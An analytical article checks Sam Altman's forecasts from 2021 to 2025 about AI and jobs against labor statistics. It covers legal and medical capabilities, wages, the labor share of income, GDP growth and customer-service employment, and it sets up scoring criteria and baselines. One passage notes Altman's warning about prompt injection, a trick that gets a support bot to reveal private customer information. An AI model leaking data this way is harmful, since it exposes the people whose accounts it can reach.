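# Sam Altman's forecasts about AI and jobs, 2021 to 2025, checked against the evidence

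## What Altman said and how to make it checkable

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Since March 2021 he has made public predictions about how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect work, in essays, podcasts, press interviews and a talk at a Federal Reserve conference on bank capital rules. They cover both what AI systems will be able to do and job displacement, meaning the loss of jobs to machines or software. He has also said, often in the same conversation, that people will find new jobs as they did after earlier technological revolutions, and that nobody knows how this will turn out.

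Enough time has passed to check part of Altman's record. His earliest predictions, in the essay "Moore's Law for Everything" (Altman, 2021), included a five-year deadline that passed in March 2026. He made his best-known prediction more than sixteen months ago, when he said that some areas of work are "totally, totally gone" (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference*, 2025). Checking the forecasts takes some care because Altman mostly spoke off the cuff and without numbers, and journalists tended to repeat him in firmer words than he had used.

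### What Altman has at stake

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Altman told the journalist Ezra Klein that it turned to private investors after the public sector showed no interest in paying for its research (Klein, 2021, *How Machine Intelligence Will Reshape Wealth And Power*). A nonprofit still governs the company, which now sells AI to consumers and businesses. Its annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months before and 20 percent below what the company had hoped for, according to *Wall Street Journal* sources cited in Landymore (2026), *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. A business in that position needs employers to believe that its products can do work they now pay people to do.

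Some of those employers were in the Federal Reserve audience that Altman addressed in July 2025. He told the audience, many of them bankers, that Morgan Stanley and Bank of New York were major partners of OpenAI, and that a whole industry was now building tools on OpenAI's models to automate contracts, marketing and customer email.

His personal stake is harder to determine. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports that he owns no OpenAI shares directly, only a "tiny, tiny sliver" through an old investment via the startup investor Y Combinator, and that he regrets not having taken the stock. He also has a large portfolio of other investments. When OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing, Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected closer scrutiny of the conflicts of interest these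 could create. Revell (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*, reports that Altman has since ruled out a listing that year, citing AI safety.

It isn't clear which way all this pushes his forecasts. Dramatic claims about what AI can do advertise the product. Dramatic claims about lost jobs may do so too, but they also alarm voters and regulators, while cheerful claims about new jobs reassure them. Altman made all three kinds of claim in the same Federal Reserve talk. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI, prefaces its recording of Altman's *Moore's Law for Everything* by asking listeners to consider how his position might affect the way he discusses the technology. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't include a rule for adjusting his forecasts up or down.

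Altman's commercial interest matters more when he reports what AI has already achieved than when he makes forecasts, which are right or wrong whoever makes them. He told the Federal Reserve audience that programmers say they are ten times more productive, and that an AI customer support agent "does not make mistakes". Because he sells AI, these statements can't serve as proof that his predictions came true. That proof has to come from measurements made by someone else.

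### The statements

Altman made the predictions on seven occasions:

- 16 March 2021: in "Moore's Law for Everything", Altman expected thinking programs to read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, and to do assembly-line work within ten.
- June 2021: he told Klein that within ten years chatbots would work as experts in any field.
- March 2023: he could see "way fewer jobs relatively soon" in customer service, in The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*.
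- 2023: in a profile in *The Atlantic*, he said that some jobs would definitely go away.
- 6 January 2025: Altman (2025), in *Reflections*, wrote that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, may "join the workforce" that year and materially change the output of companies.
- 22 July 2025: at the Federal Reserve conference, he described some areas of work as "totally, totally gone", with customer support as his example, and expected a "robotics wave" in three to seven years.
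- 10 September 2025: he was confident that AI would cost many customer support workers their jobs and would affect nurses little, and unsure about programmers, in The Singju Post's *Transcript OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's Interview on Tucker Carlson Show*.

### From a remark to a claim

Checking a forecast should start with Altman's own words, because headlines tend to omit hedges. Altman wrote in "Reflections" that "we may see" the first AI agents join the workforce in 2025. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) quoted that sentence correctly but also reported that he predicted agents "will" do so. After the Carlson interview, Roche (2025) went further in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Now Claims AI Will Take Customer Service Jobs*, published on the trade site CX Today, reporting that Altman said AI would take customer service jobs first and that programmers "could be next". Altman had not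 said which jobs would go first, and he had said he didn't know whether there would be more or fewer programming jobs in another five or ten years.

The Federal Reserve talk is a harder case because the hedge and the claim are far apart. Altman opened his answer on the labor market with "no one knows what happens next". The line about areas of work being totally gone came about a dozen pages later in the transcript, in reply to a different question, so quoting it alone omits the warning. But a warning that broad can't invalidate everything after it, or Altman would have made no forecasts at all. A fair reading gives more weight to hedges he attached to a particular claim, such as "I'm not even certain about that," which he told Fridman straight after his guess about customer service.

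(The Federal Reserve published its own transcript. The podcast transcripts come from a third party and contain slips, such as "Dolly" for OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, but nothing of that sort alters a forecast about jobs.)

The next step is to separate capability claims from employment claims. A capability claim is about what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them for it. An employment claim is about how many people hold a kind of job, or what they are paid. Altman told the Federal Reserve audience that ChatGPT is, most of the time, "a better diagnostician than most doctors in the world". He also said that people still go to doctors, and that he would not want to entrust his own medical fate to ChatGPT without one. If he is right on both counts, the capability claim can be true without doctors losing their jobs.

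Adoption, the extent to which firms and workers use AI, lies between what the software can do and what happens to employment. It can lag for reasons that have little to do with how good the software is. For example, Klein pointed out to Altman in 2021 that people consult lawyers partly to avoid getting sued. Even full adoption doesn't determine the number of jobs, since cheaper work can bring in more customers. A high test score therefore cannot confirm a claim about employment. A fall in employment is also not enough to show that AI was the cause, since a recession or moving the work abroad would produce the same fall.

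Each claim then needs four details: what should happen, to whom, by when, and how surely. The 2021 prediction about legal documents mostly meets this standard. Altman wrote that programs "will" read them, the deadline is March 2026, and a claim about capability doesn't need to name any workers. A line from the Federal Reserve talk, that there are cases where "entire classes of jobs will go away", doesn't specify which classes or by what year. A scorer who fills such gaps with a reasonable guess is partly testing that guess.

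Anyone checking a forecast should choose the data series and the baseline before looking at the results. Employment in a single occupation can look different in a survey of households, a survey of employers and a private firm's count of online résumés. Someone who looks at all of them before choosing has a good chance of finding the answer they wanted. Nobody can choose blind when the forecasts are already years old, so the practical substitute is to choose the series that matches the forecast's wording. A claim about jobs should be checked against a count of jobs, not a count of job advertisements or announced layoffs.

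The baseline is an ordinary forecast, such as an official projection, made before Altman's prediction or at about the same time. A prediction deserves credit only for what it gets right beyond that baseline. If government statisticians already expected an occupation to shrink by 5 percent in a decade, and it does, a person who predicted decline was correct but told nobody anything new.

The comparison ends in one of five verdicts.

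| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Borne out | The event happened as Altman described it, by his date if he gave one, and went beyond the baseline where a baseline exists |
| Partly borne out | Some of the claim came true, or the direction was right but the size or timing fell short |
| Not borne out so far | The date passed without the event, or the claim has no date and the data show no movement toward it beyond the baseline |
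| Not yet due | The date, or the end of the stated window, still lies ahead and the event has not happened |
| Cannot be scored | The claim is too vague to say what would count, or no data exist that could settle it |

People who study forecasting often prefer a numerical score, and a common one is the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The average over many forecasts shows whether a person's confidence is justified.

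Nobody can compute a Brier score for Altman, because he gave no probabilities. He used phrases like "may", "I could believe it", "I'm confident" and "will". If something he said "may" happen does happen, a scorer who reads "may" as 20 percent gives him 0.64, and one who reads it as 60 percent gives him 0.16. The fourfold difference comes only from how the scorer reads the word. Altman did roughly rank his predictions, at least to Carlson, by saying which ones he felt confident about and which he didn't. Readers can check whether the confident ones prove accurate more often, but there are too few of them for the result to be strong evidence.

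A missing date causes a different problem. If entire classes of jobs "will go away" at some unstated time, a defender can still say in 2050 that the time hasn't come yet. Such a claim can be off course, for instance if employment keeps growing where Altman expected it to shrink, but it can't strictly fail. That is why the verdict includes the words "so far". For a claim with a date, the same verdict means the forecast was wrong, even if the event happens a year late.

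### A worked example: the robotics wave

Near the end of the Federal Reserve session, Peter Hooper of Deutsche Bank asked Altman to say more about the job losses and gains he expected. Altman talked about customer support, doctors and programmers, then physical work. He said people would go on doing physical work "for a while", "but when this robotics wave comes crashing in another three to seven years", it would be a really big thing for society to reckon with.

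Altman's explicit claim is about capability: robots will arrive in large numbers. The claim about employment is implied, and comes mostly from the question he was answering. He gave a time window, which he usually did not do. Counting from 22 July 2025, it runs from July 2028 to July 2032. He said "when" rather than "if", so he took the arrival for granted, and his "I think" applied only to how much it would matter.

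Earlier in the Federal Reserve transcript, Altman had said that robots would take "a lot longer" than software. By 2030, he said, a software application that cost $100,000 to write in 2020 might cost ten cents, while the price of an emergency parcel delivery might have risen from $100 to $1,000. A humanoid robot that could drive the car, carry the package upstairs and press the elevator button would still take a while. This complicates the timing, because 2030 falls inside the window. The two remarks are consistent if the wave comes late in the window, or if it reaches factories and warehouses well before it reaches couriers, but Altman didn't say which he meant.

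The 2021 essay's ten-year deadline for assembly-line work, March 2031, falls within the window. A wave that arrived in the window's last sixteen months would therefore be on time for the 2025 forecast but late for the 2021 one.

As of December 2026, the verdict is "not yet due". A shortage of capable robots before July 2028 is no evidence against Altman; if anything, he predicted it. If a wave of them arrives before then, he was too cautious. If it arrives between July 2028 and July 2032, he was right, and if it hasn't arrived by the end of that period, he was wrong.

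That assumes people can agree on what a wave is, and Altman's claim lacks most of the details needed to check it. He didn't say which jobs he had in mind (drivers, warehouse pickers, builders or cleaners, for example), how many of them would go, or in which country. It is also unclear whether a driverless taxi counts as a robot, or whether society would be reckoning with unemployment, lower pay or just a long political argument.

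A checkable version of the forecast might say that by July 2032, US employment of delivery drivers, warehouse workers and assemblers will be at least 20 percent below the level officially projected in 2025, mainly because robots do the work. Only the robots and the date come from Altman, and everything else is invented. If the threshold were 5 percent, the same data could count as a success instead of a miss. Unless Altman specifies the jobs and the number, the forecast could still be impossible to score in July 2032, even if robots are working in thousands of warehouses by then.

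## Scoring the 2021 essay: what AI can do and what labor is worth

Moore's law is the observation that computer chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. In "Moore's Law for Everything", Altman hoped that AI would do something similar for the price of housing, food and education. He argued that as AI took over more of the work people do, most goods and services would get cheaper, because labor is their main cost. Income would move from workers to the owners of companies and land, and unless governments redistributed it, most people would end up worse off than they were in 2021. He proposed an American Equity Fund, which would collect a yearly tax of 2.5 percent on the value of large companies and private land and share it among all adults. After a decade, each adult would receive about $13,500 a year.

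One of these steps can fail even if the others succeed. For example, a program may do most of a law firm's research while clients pay as much as before, because the firm keeps the saving. Altman also conceded to Klein, in *How Machine Intelligence Will Reshape Wealth And Power*, that technology was necessary but not sufficient to make housing, health care and college affordable. Klein thought housing was mainly a zoning problem.

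### The dated claims about capability

In March 2021 Altman predicted that within five years programs "that can think" would read legal documents and give medical advice. They were doing both before the five years were up. In March 2023 the legal software company Casetext released CoCounsel, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 and reviews contracts and other documents for lawyers. Thomson Reuters bought Casetext that summer for $650 million. Lawyers also used ordinary ChatGPT, and in June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two of them and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up.

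In 2024, the health policy organization KFF polled US adults and found that about one in six used AI chatbots at least once a month for health information and advice. That is enough to support the essay's claim about medical advice, since Altman didn't say there how good the advice would be. Usage figures can't show whether AI has met the higher standard he set a few months later, when he told Klein to expect AI medical advisors that would give better advice than people could "maybe get anywhere in the world".

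The verdict on this forecast is "borne out", although a weak version of it was arguably already true when Altman made it. In 2021, law firms already used software to search documents, and websites matched symptoms to illnesses. Now one general-purpose program does both jobs and answers follow-up questions, which seems a fair reading of "can think", whether or not machines actually think.

Altman expected the same kind of program to do assembly-line work, and "maybe even become companions", by March 2031. The prediction about companions came true more than four years before that date. A Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33 percent had used AI as a companion, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026).

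Assembly-line work is further behind. Industrial robots have welded and painted cars for decades, but they mostly repeat fixed movements, and Altman meant machines that think. The robot maker Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had worked ten-hour shifts at BMW's factory in South Carolina, where they loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding. This is real factory work, but only one task at one plant, and the numbers come from the company itself. The deadline for Altman's claim has not yet passed, nor has the one for the robotics wave he forecast in 2025.

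In the Klein interview, Altman added a broader forecast that by June 2031 people would be able to use a chatbot as an expert doctor, teacher or lawyer. It would both answer questions and carry out work. His examples were a contract, a diagnosis, a flight booking, a short film and help with a computer program. He summed this up as "most repetitive human work and some creative human work".

Neither part of the forecast is due yet. AI products now attempt everything on that list, so the part about expert chatbots looks likely to come true on time. The part about repetitive work is less certain, because much of that work is physical, such as stacking shelves, cleaning rooms and picking fruit, and a chatbot can't do it without a robot. If Altman meant repetitive work at a desk, he may well be right by 2031, but he didn't specify that.

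### Two meanings of "the price of labor"

Altman wrote that the price of many kinds of labor "will fall toward zero" once sufficiently powerful AI "joins the workforce". This could mean that getting a task done will cost almost nothing because a machine does it, or that the people who used to do the task will earn almost nothing for it.

The example Altman gave Klein fits both meanings. An expert lawyer might charge $1,000 an hour to answer a question, and a programmer $200, but a computer might do the same thinking for a couple of cents of electricity. Highly paid workers would then have much less bargaining power. Altman accepted Klein's point about legal protection and said clients might keep going to a human lawyer, who could be 10 or 100 times more efficient and wouldn't need a staff of researchers.

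In that case the task gets cheap, but the lawyer's hourly wage may not fall. Suppose a contract takes ten hours at $1,000 an hour, with nine spent on research and drafting and one on checking the result and taking responsibility for it. If AI does the first nine hours for a few cents, the bill drops from $10,000 to about $1,000. The lawyer still earns $1,000 an hour, and may be busier than before if cheaper contracts attract more clients, but the people who used to do the research lose that work.

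The cost of machine work has fallen. In *Three Observations*, a February 2025 blog post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. As an example, he said the price of a token, the fragment of text by which AI companies bill, dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024.

OpenAI's own price list doesn't support that example. A million tokens of input cost $30 with GPT-4 at its launch and $5 with GPT-4o, a sixfold drop. The figure of 150 is closer to the drop for GPT-4o mini, a smaller and weaker model that cost 15 cents. The cost of a task also doesn't fall in proportion to token prices, because newer models often write long reasoning before they answer. Still, a sixfold drop in little more than a year is far faster than wages fall.

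US wages have barely moved in real terms since Altman's essay came out in March 2021. Average hourly earnings in the private sector rose 20 percent, from $29.96 that month to $36.00 in March 2025, according to the government's monthly jobs reports, while consumer prices rose 21 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that real hourly compensation, meaning pay and benefits after inflation, fell 0.1 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

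(The comparison is slightly unfair to 2025. The pandemic had put many low-paid people out of work by March 2021, and their absence raised the average wage.)

Average wages grew at an annual rate of 3.65 percent in the three months to November 2026, according to *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026). An average could hide a collapse in a few occupations, but Altman wrote "many kinds of labor", though not all, and if pay had dropped close to zero in many occupations, the average would show it. His forecast is therefore not borne out so far for wages, though it is partly borne out for the cost of getting tasks done, in the case of tasks that AI can finish without much human help.

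### Has AI joined the workforce?

A defender of Altman could reply that the forecast about wages has a condition attached, and that AI hasn't really joined the workforce yet. Surveys from 2026 give this some support. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), though the share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), Gallup found that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. (The Census Bureau counts firms and Gallup counts people, so the two figures don't conflict.)

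Using AI doesn't always make a difference to the business, either. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 37 percent of companies said AI had had any effect on their operating profit, and that share had stopped growing.

AI has joined the workforce in some software companies, but hardly at all in many other places. Asking a chatbot to tidy up an email every few months doesn't count. Today's wages are therefore weak evidence against what Altman expects in the long run. The forecast's condition that AI be "sufficiently powerful" is also a flaw, because as long as wages hold up, someone can say that AI hasn't met it yet.

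### From labor to capital

Altman wrote in the essay's opening paragraph that "even more power will shift from labor to capital." Power is hard to measure, but income is a reasonable stand-in, and the usual statistic is the labor share, the part of national or business income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 52.8 percent for US businesses outside farming in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives a figure of 63.9 percent for the start of 2000.

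Most of that fall came before generative AI. The Bureau's release allows a rough estimate for 2017, because the labor share is the labor cost of a unit of output divided by its price. By the second quarter of 2026, labor costs per unit were 24.0 percent higher than in 2017, and the prices businesses received were 32.5 percent higher. Dividing 1.240 by 1.325 gives 0.936, so the labor share was about 6.4 percent lower than in 2017, when it must have been about 56.4 percent. (These indexes include farms, which makes very little difference.)

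The labor share therefore fell by about 7.5 percentage points between 2000 and 2017, and by about 3.6 points after that. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so at least two-thirds of the decline happened before most people had heard of generative AI.

How well Altman's forecast scores depends heavily on the baseline. Extending a straight line through the figures for 2000 and 2017 gives about 52.5 percent for mid-2026, almost exactly what happened, so by that measure his forecast added nothing new. But the share fell fastest in the 2000s and was fairly steady in the 2010s. A forecaster looking at the most recent decade in 2021 could reasonably have expected no change, and Altman's forecast was better than that. The 2000 figure also comes from an older edition of the data, which the Bureau may have revised since.

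The timing of the latest drop doesn't point clearly to AI. By the same calculation, the labor share averaged about 54.5 percent in both 2024 and 2025, and most of the fall since then came in the first half of 2026. If machines were replacing workers on a large scale, hours worked should have fallen or output per hour jumped. But in the second quarter, hours rose slightly and output per hour grew more slowly than its long-run average. The price of business output did jump, rising at an annual rate of 7.4 percent while hourly pay rose at 2.4 percent.

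Some of the extra profit may well have gone to companies that sell AI chips and computing power. That shift from labor to capital would have come from spending on AI rather than from AI doing people's jobs.

A broader measure of workers' share of income has also fallen. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total income earned in the US economy, in the third quarter of 2026. That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. This series covers the whole economy, so the 49.6 percent isn't a further drop from the Bureau's 52.8.

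Altman thinks the shift is under way. At a BlackRock conference in March 2026, he said that capitalism has relied on workers and owners each having some power, and that this would no longer hold if people in many jobs struggled "to outwork a GPU", the type of chip that runs AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). He added that he didn't think anyone knew what to do about it, although he had published a plan with specific tax rates almost exactly five years earlier. He also said that almost every company that lays people off now blames AI, "whether or not it really is about AI".

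Altman's forecast was partly right. Income has moved in the direction he predicted, but the change is close to the long-run trend, and nobody has shown that AI caused much of it.

### Extremely rapid growth

Altman wanted the full tax for his fund to start only after US gross domestic product (GDP) had grown by 50 percent. He noted that the last such increase had taken 13 years, but promised that "once AI starts to arrive, growth will be extremely rapid". (The 13 years are right only if inflation counts as growth. Real GDP grew by roughly half as much over that time.)

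Recent growth has been uneven and, on the whole, ordinary. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts real GDP growth at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second. An early estimate for the fourth quarter was 2.9 percent (cited in Chinn, *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*, 2026). Real GDP hardly grew in the first and last quarters of 2025 (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). The average since 1947 is 3.1 percent (Econbrowser, *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3*, 2026). Even at a steady 4.3 percent, the economy would take nearly ten years to grow by half.

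Productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better measure of AI's effects because it excludes growth that comes from more hours of work. In businesses outside farming, it grew by 2.1 percent a year between the end of 2019 and mid-2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but no faster than the average since 1947. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the jobs website, listed early effects of AI as one possible reason why output has grown faster than hours, along with other efficiency gains and better use of existing staff.

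AI has also added to GDP through data center construction, which the essay didn't discuss. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that this construction has so far raised the level of US GDP by a total of about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the effects of the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is small partly because so much of the equipment is imported, as Econbrowser also noted. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

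The forecast has not come true so far. Construction and chip purchases have added little growth, and it is not the kind Altman had in mind.

### Prices that halve every two years

In the essay's most famous passage, Altman imagines a world where, for decades, everything became "half as expensive every two years". Five years at that rate is 2.5 halvings, which would reduce prices to (1/2)^2.5, or about 18%, of their starting level. A basket that cost $100 in March 2021 would then have cost about $18 in March 2026. US consumer prices instead rose by about a quarter over roughly that period, so the basket would cost around $125, about seven times as much.

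That comparison is a bit harsh, because central banks try to keep prices rising slowly regardless of changes in technology. If AI made everything cheaper to produce, pay might rise faster than prices. But to match Altman's image, an hour's pay would have to buy almost six times as much as in 2021, and it buys about the same.

Cheap labor alone couldn't have kept halving prices. Workers receive about 53 percent of the income that US businesses generate, so if all labor became free, businesses passed on the whole saving and nothing else changed, prices would fall by roughly half, once. For prices to keep halving, the cost of everything else would have to collapse too. Altman's answer was that robots would build other robots, which would make the machines cheap as well. His example was a house built by robots from materials found on site, on land the owner already has. But the price of land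 is a large part of what keeps most people who can't afford a house from buying one.

Businesses may also keep the savings. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, the labor cost per unit of business output rose 1.4 percent, but its price rose 4.7 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

The halving cannot be scored as a forecast, because Altman presented it as a possibility and gave no deadline. He introduced it with the words "Imagine a world", called "Moore's Law for everything" a rallying cry, and wrote that technology "can deliver" it. A few lines earlier, he did predict that "AI will lower the cost of goods and services", and that has not happened so far for consumer prices as a whole.

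Altman hasn't given up on the idea. Lichtenberg reported that he talked at the BlackRock conference about a "forever deflationary world" in which GDP might plummet. US consumer prices were rising at nearly 4 percent a year that spring.

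## Scoring the customer-service prediction

Altman has repeatedly made predictions about customer support, growing more confident over two and a half years. When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him in March 2023 whether he worried about AI replacing jobs, Altman had to search for an example before settling on customer service. He said he could see "way fewer jobs relatively soon" there, but wasn't even certain about that, according to The Singju Post. Fridman suggested that AI might answer basic questions about how to use a product. Altman had a broader range of tasks in mind, covering whatever call center employees were doing at the time.

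In July 2025, Altman told the Federal Reserve audience that some areas were "totally, totally gone", and talked about support bots. In September he told the television host Tucker Carlson he was "confident" that "a lot of" people who do phone or computer support would lose their jobs because AI would do the work better. His confidence rose over this period, but the size of the loss he predicted rose and then fell, since "totally gone" implies all of the jobs and "a lot of" does not.

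### Three claims in one answer

Altman made the Federal Reserve remark in the same answer to Peter Hooper as his robotics forecast. According to the Federal Reserve transcript, he said that calling customer support a couple of years earlier meant going through a phone tree, talking to four different people who got it wrong, and spending hours on hold. Now, he said, an AI picks up and solves the problem in one call.

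Altman's answer contains three claims. The capability claim is that the bot can do everything a human agent at the company could do and "does not make mistakes". The adoption claim is that when people call customer support, "you're going to be talking to an AI". The employment claim, that the job category disappears, is the least explicit. His sentence about areas being totally gone has no verb, so he may have meant that they were already gone or that they would be, and he never said outright that the jobs would disappear. But Hooper had asked about jobs, so *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026) reasonably treats the answer as a prediction about the industry.

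Altman gave no date for his claims about customer service, and he had said earlier in the talk that no one knows what happens next. His claim about what the bots can do doesn't need a date, because he was describing bots that companies were already using in July 2025.

### What the bots could do

A good test of the capability claim would give the same random sample of customer requests to a company's bot and to its human agents, then compare their resolution rates (the share of requests settled without anyone else stepping in) and error rates (the share settled wrongly). The resolution rate is misleading on its own because a bot that confidently gives wrong answers can still score well on it. The results would apply only to that company, because companies get different kinds of requests, and tracking a parcel is much easier than sorting out a disputed insurance claim.

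Altman's claim that AI customer service "does not make mistakes" fails even without such a test, because he contradicted it in the same talk. He said that AI still couldn't handle tasks as long as those people can. He also warned the bankers about prompt injection, in which someone tricks a model into revealing private information, which would be a serious mistake for a support bot with access to customer accounts. He estimated, without giving a source, that GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, made up 0.1 percent of its answers or less. At 0.1 percent, a company that answers a million questions a year would give 1,000 made-up answers.

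The claim that bots could do "everything" is harder to check. Roche collected reactions from people at Five9, Crescendo, QontactAI and Glia, which all sell support automation and so had a reason to agree with Altman, but most of these people didn't. Jake Tyler of Glia thought "totally gone" might be right for some uses at some businesses, but that many steps in companies' processes still needed people. The firms may also have had a reason to disagree with Altman, since they sell to call center managers, whose departments he expected to disappear. Almost a year later, Fortune (2026) reported that some academics, including the Cornell sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky, still expected call centers to survive because of the technology's weaknesses.

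The forum post *Where will call center workers go* gives an economic reason for doubt. A human agent costs $2 to $10 per call and an AI agent will cost pennies, yet companies such as AT&T and Wells Fargo employ more than 30,000 call center workers. If software could already do all their work without errors, the companies would be wasting an enormous amount of money. The post's explanation is that "the tech isn't there yet", but slow procurement and old computer systems could also explain part of the delay, so the argument is only suggestive.

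The evidence so far does not support Altman's capability claim. Few people disputed that bots could handle many routine requests by 2025, but Altman said they could do "everything" and made "no mistakes". AI models have improved a lot since then, and today's best bots may be closer to his description, but he was describing bots as of July 2025.

### Who answers the phone

"Talking to an AI" could mean that software answers the phone or that it handles the whole call. Automated menus answered phones long before ChatGPT, so Altman was predicting something new only if he meant the whole call.

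Some companies have moved in that direction. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, boasted of cutting 4,000 support agents, and Oracle announced in 2024 that it aimed to automate "all" of customer support, according to Roche. Both companies sell AI software, so these statements are partly advertising. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, reports that the call center operator TP wants to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts. It also reports that the head of TP's competitor TaskUs has said AI agents could cut support costs by 25 to 50 percent. Even a 50 percent saving would leave plenty of work for people.

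Other companies have changed course. *Where will call center workers go* mentions a few high-profile employers that dismissed call center staff and rehired them shortly afterward. The research firm Gartner predicted in 2025 that, by 2027, half of the companies planning to cut support staff would abandon those plans. That is a forecast too, so it can't settle whether Altman's was right. It is also about staff rather than calls, and a company could send most calls to AI while keeping all its agents for the difficult ones.

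Employment figures give a rough limit on how far automation had gone. US employers had about 9 percent fewer customer service representatives in May 2025 than in May 2023. If AI had gone from handling no contacts to handling 90 percent of them in that time, and each remaining worker dealt with as many as before, people would still be handling 91 percent of the original number. That would be a tenth of all contacts only if the total had grown about ninefold in two years, which is very hard to believe.

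In the United States, people were still handling a large share of contacts until at least mid-2025. But Value the Markets' *AI shakes up the call center industry* reports that AI agents have taken over more of the routine work. The claim about adoption has proved partly right, and because Altman gave no deadline, the rest could still come true.

### US jobs and the official baseline

The Bureau of Labor Statistics had forecast a decline in customer service jobs six months before Altman told Fridman that there could be fewer of them. Its *Employment Projections* (2022), published on 8 September 2022, twelve weeks before ChatGPT, projected that office and administrative support jobs would decline by 2031 and named the automation of tasks as a main factor behind many of the largest losses. The Bureau projected that customer service representative jobs would fall by 4 percent between 2021 and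 2031, or about 0.4 percent a year, according to the handbook text reproduced in Truity's *Customer Service Representative*.

The Bureau runs a survey of employers, which counts jobs, and a survey of households, which counts people. The household figures here cover only full-time employees.

| Year | Jobs, employer survey (May) | Full-time employees, household survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,858,710 | 2,157,000 |
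| 2024 | 2,725,930 | 1,936,000 |
| 2025 | 2,595,750 | 1,928,000 |
| Change, 2023 to 2025 | −9.2% | −10.6% |

The employer survey is the better match for a claim about jobs. Its 2023 figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*, and its 2024 figure from a copy of the results in *Customer Service Representatives salary*. The Daily Herald reports a further loss of 130,180 jobs, or 4.8 percent, in the year to May 2025. Total US employment grew by 0.8 percent that year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026), so a general slump can't explain the loss. Customer service was losing jobs more than ten times as fast as the Bureau had projected in 2022.

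Altman's prediction looks worse against the household survey if the comparison starts earlier. FRED's *Employed full time*, from the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database, shows 1,863,000 full-time customer service representatives in 2021, and the number was 3.5 percent higher in 2025. However, 2021 is a poor starting point because the pandemic had reduced employment, as the Bureau warned when it made its projections. Nearly all of the recent drop came between 2023 and 2024. In 2025 the number fell by only 0.4 percent, although an estimate for a single occupation can vary by chance from year to year.

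Altman's March 2023 forecast was partly right. Employment fell well beyond the baseline, but most people would take "way fewer jobs" to mean a loss of more than one in eleven.

These figures are of little help in judging his July 2025 forecast, since the latest employer count was taken two months before he spoke. He may have meant that customer-service jobs were already gone, but the count shows that about 2.6 million Americans still had them.

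The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects customer-service jobs to decline but not disappear. Its August 2026 table, *Occupations with the largest job declines*, projects a fall of 5.3 percent, from 2,666,000 jobs in 2025 to 2,524,100 in 2035. (This series counts more kinds of worker than the employer survey.) The Bureau expects only cashiers and general office clerks to lose more jobs.

But the Bureau of Labor Statistics has a poor record of forecasting this occupation. An earlier edition of its *Customer Service Representatives* put employment at 2,982,900 in 2022 and projected a loss of 162,700 jobs by 2032. The 2025 count is 316,900 lower than the 2022 figure. Changes in method between editions may account for some of the gap, but the occupation appears to have lost almost twice as many jobs in three years as the Bureau had expected in ten. The decline would have to slow sharply to match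 the new projection.

### How long "gone" would take

Revelio Labs more recently estimated that global call center headcount was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Headcount had been lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters. Before that, it had not fallen year over year in any quarter since at least 2009.

A fall of 5.3 percent in under three years is about 2 percent a year. If "totally gone" means a loss of 90 percent, reaching it at that rate would take about 114 years (0.98ⁿ = 0.1). At the 4.8 percent a year that US employers reported most recently, it would take about 47 years.

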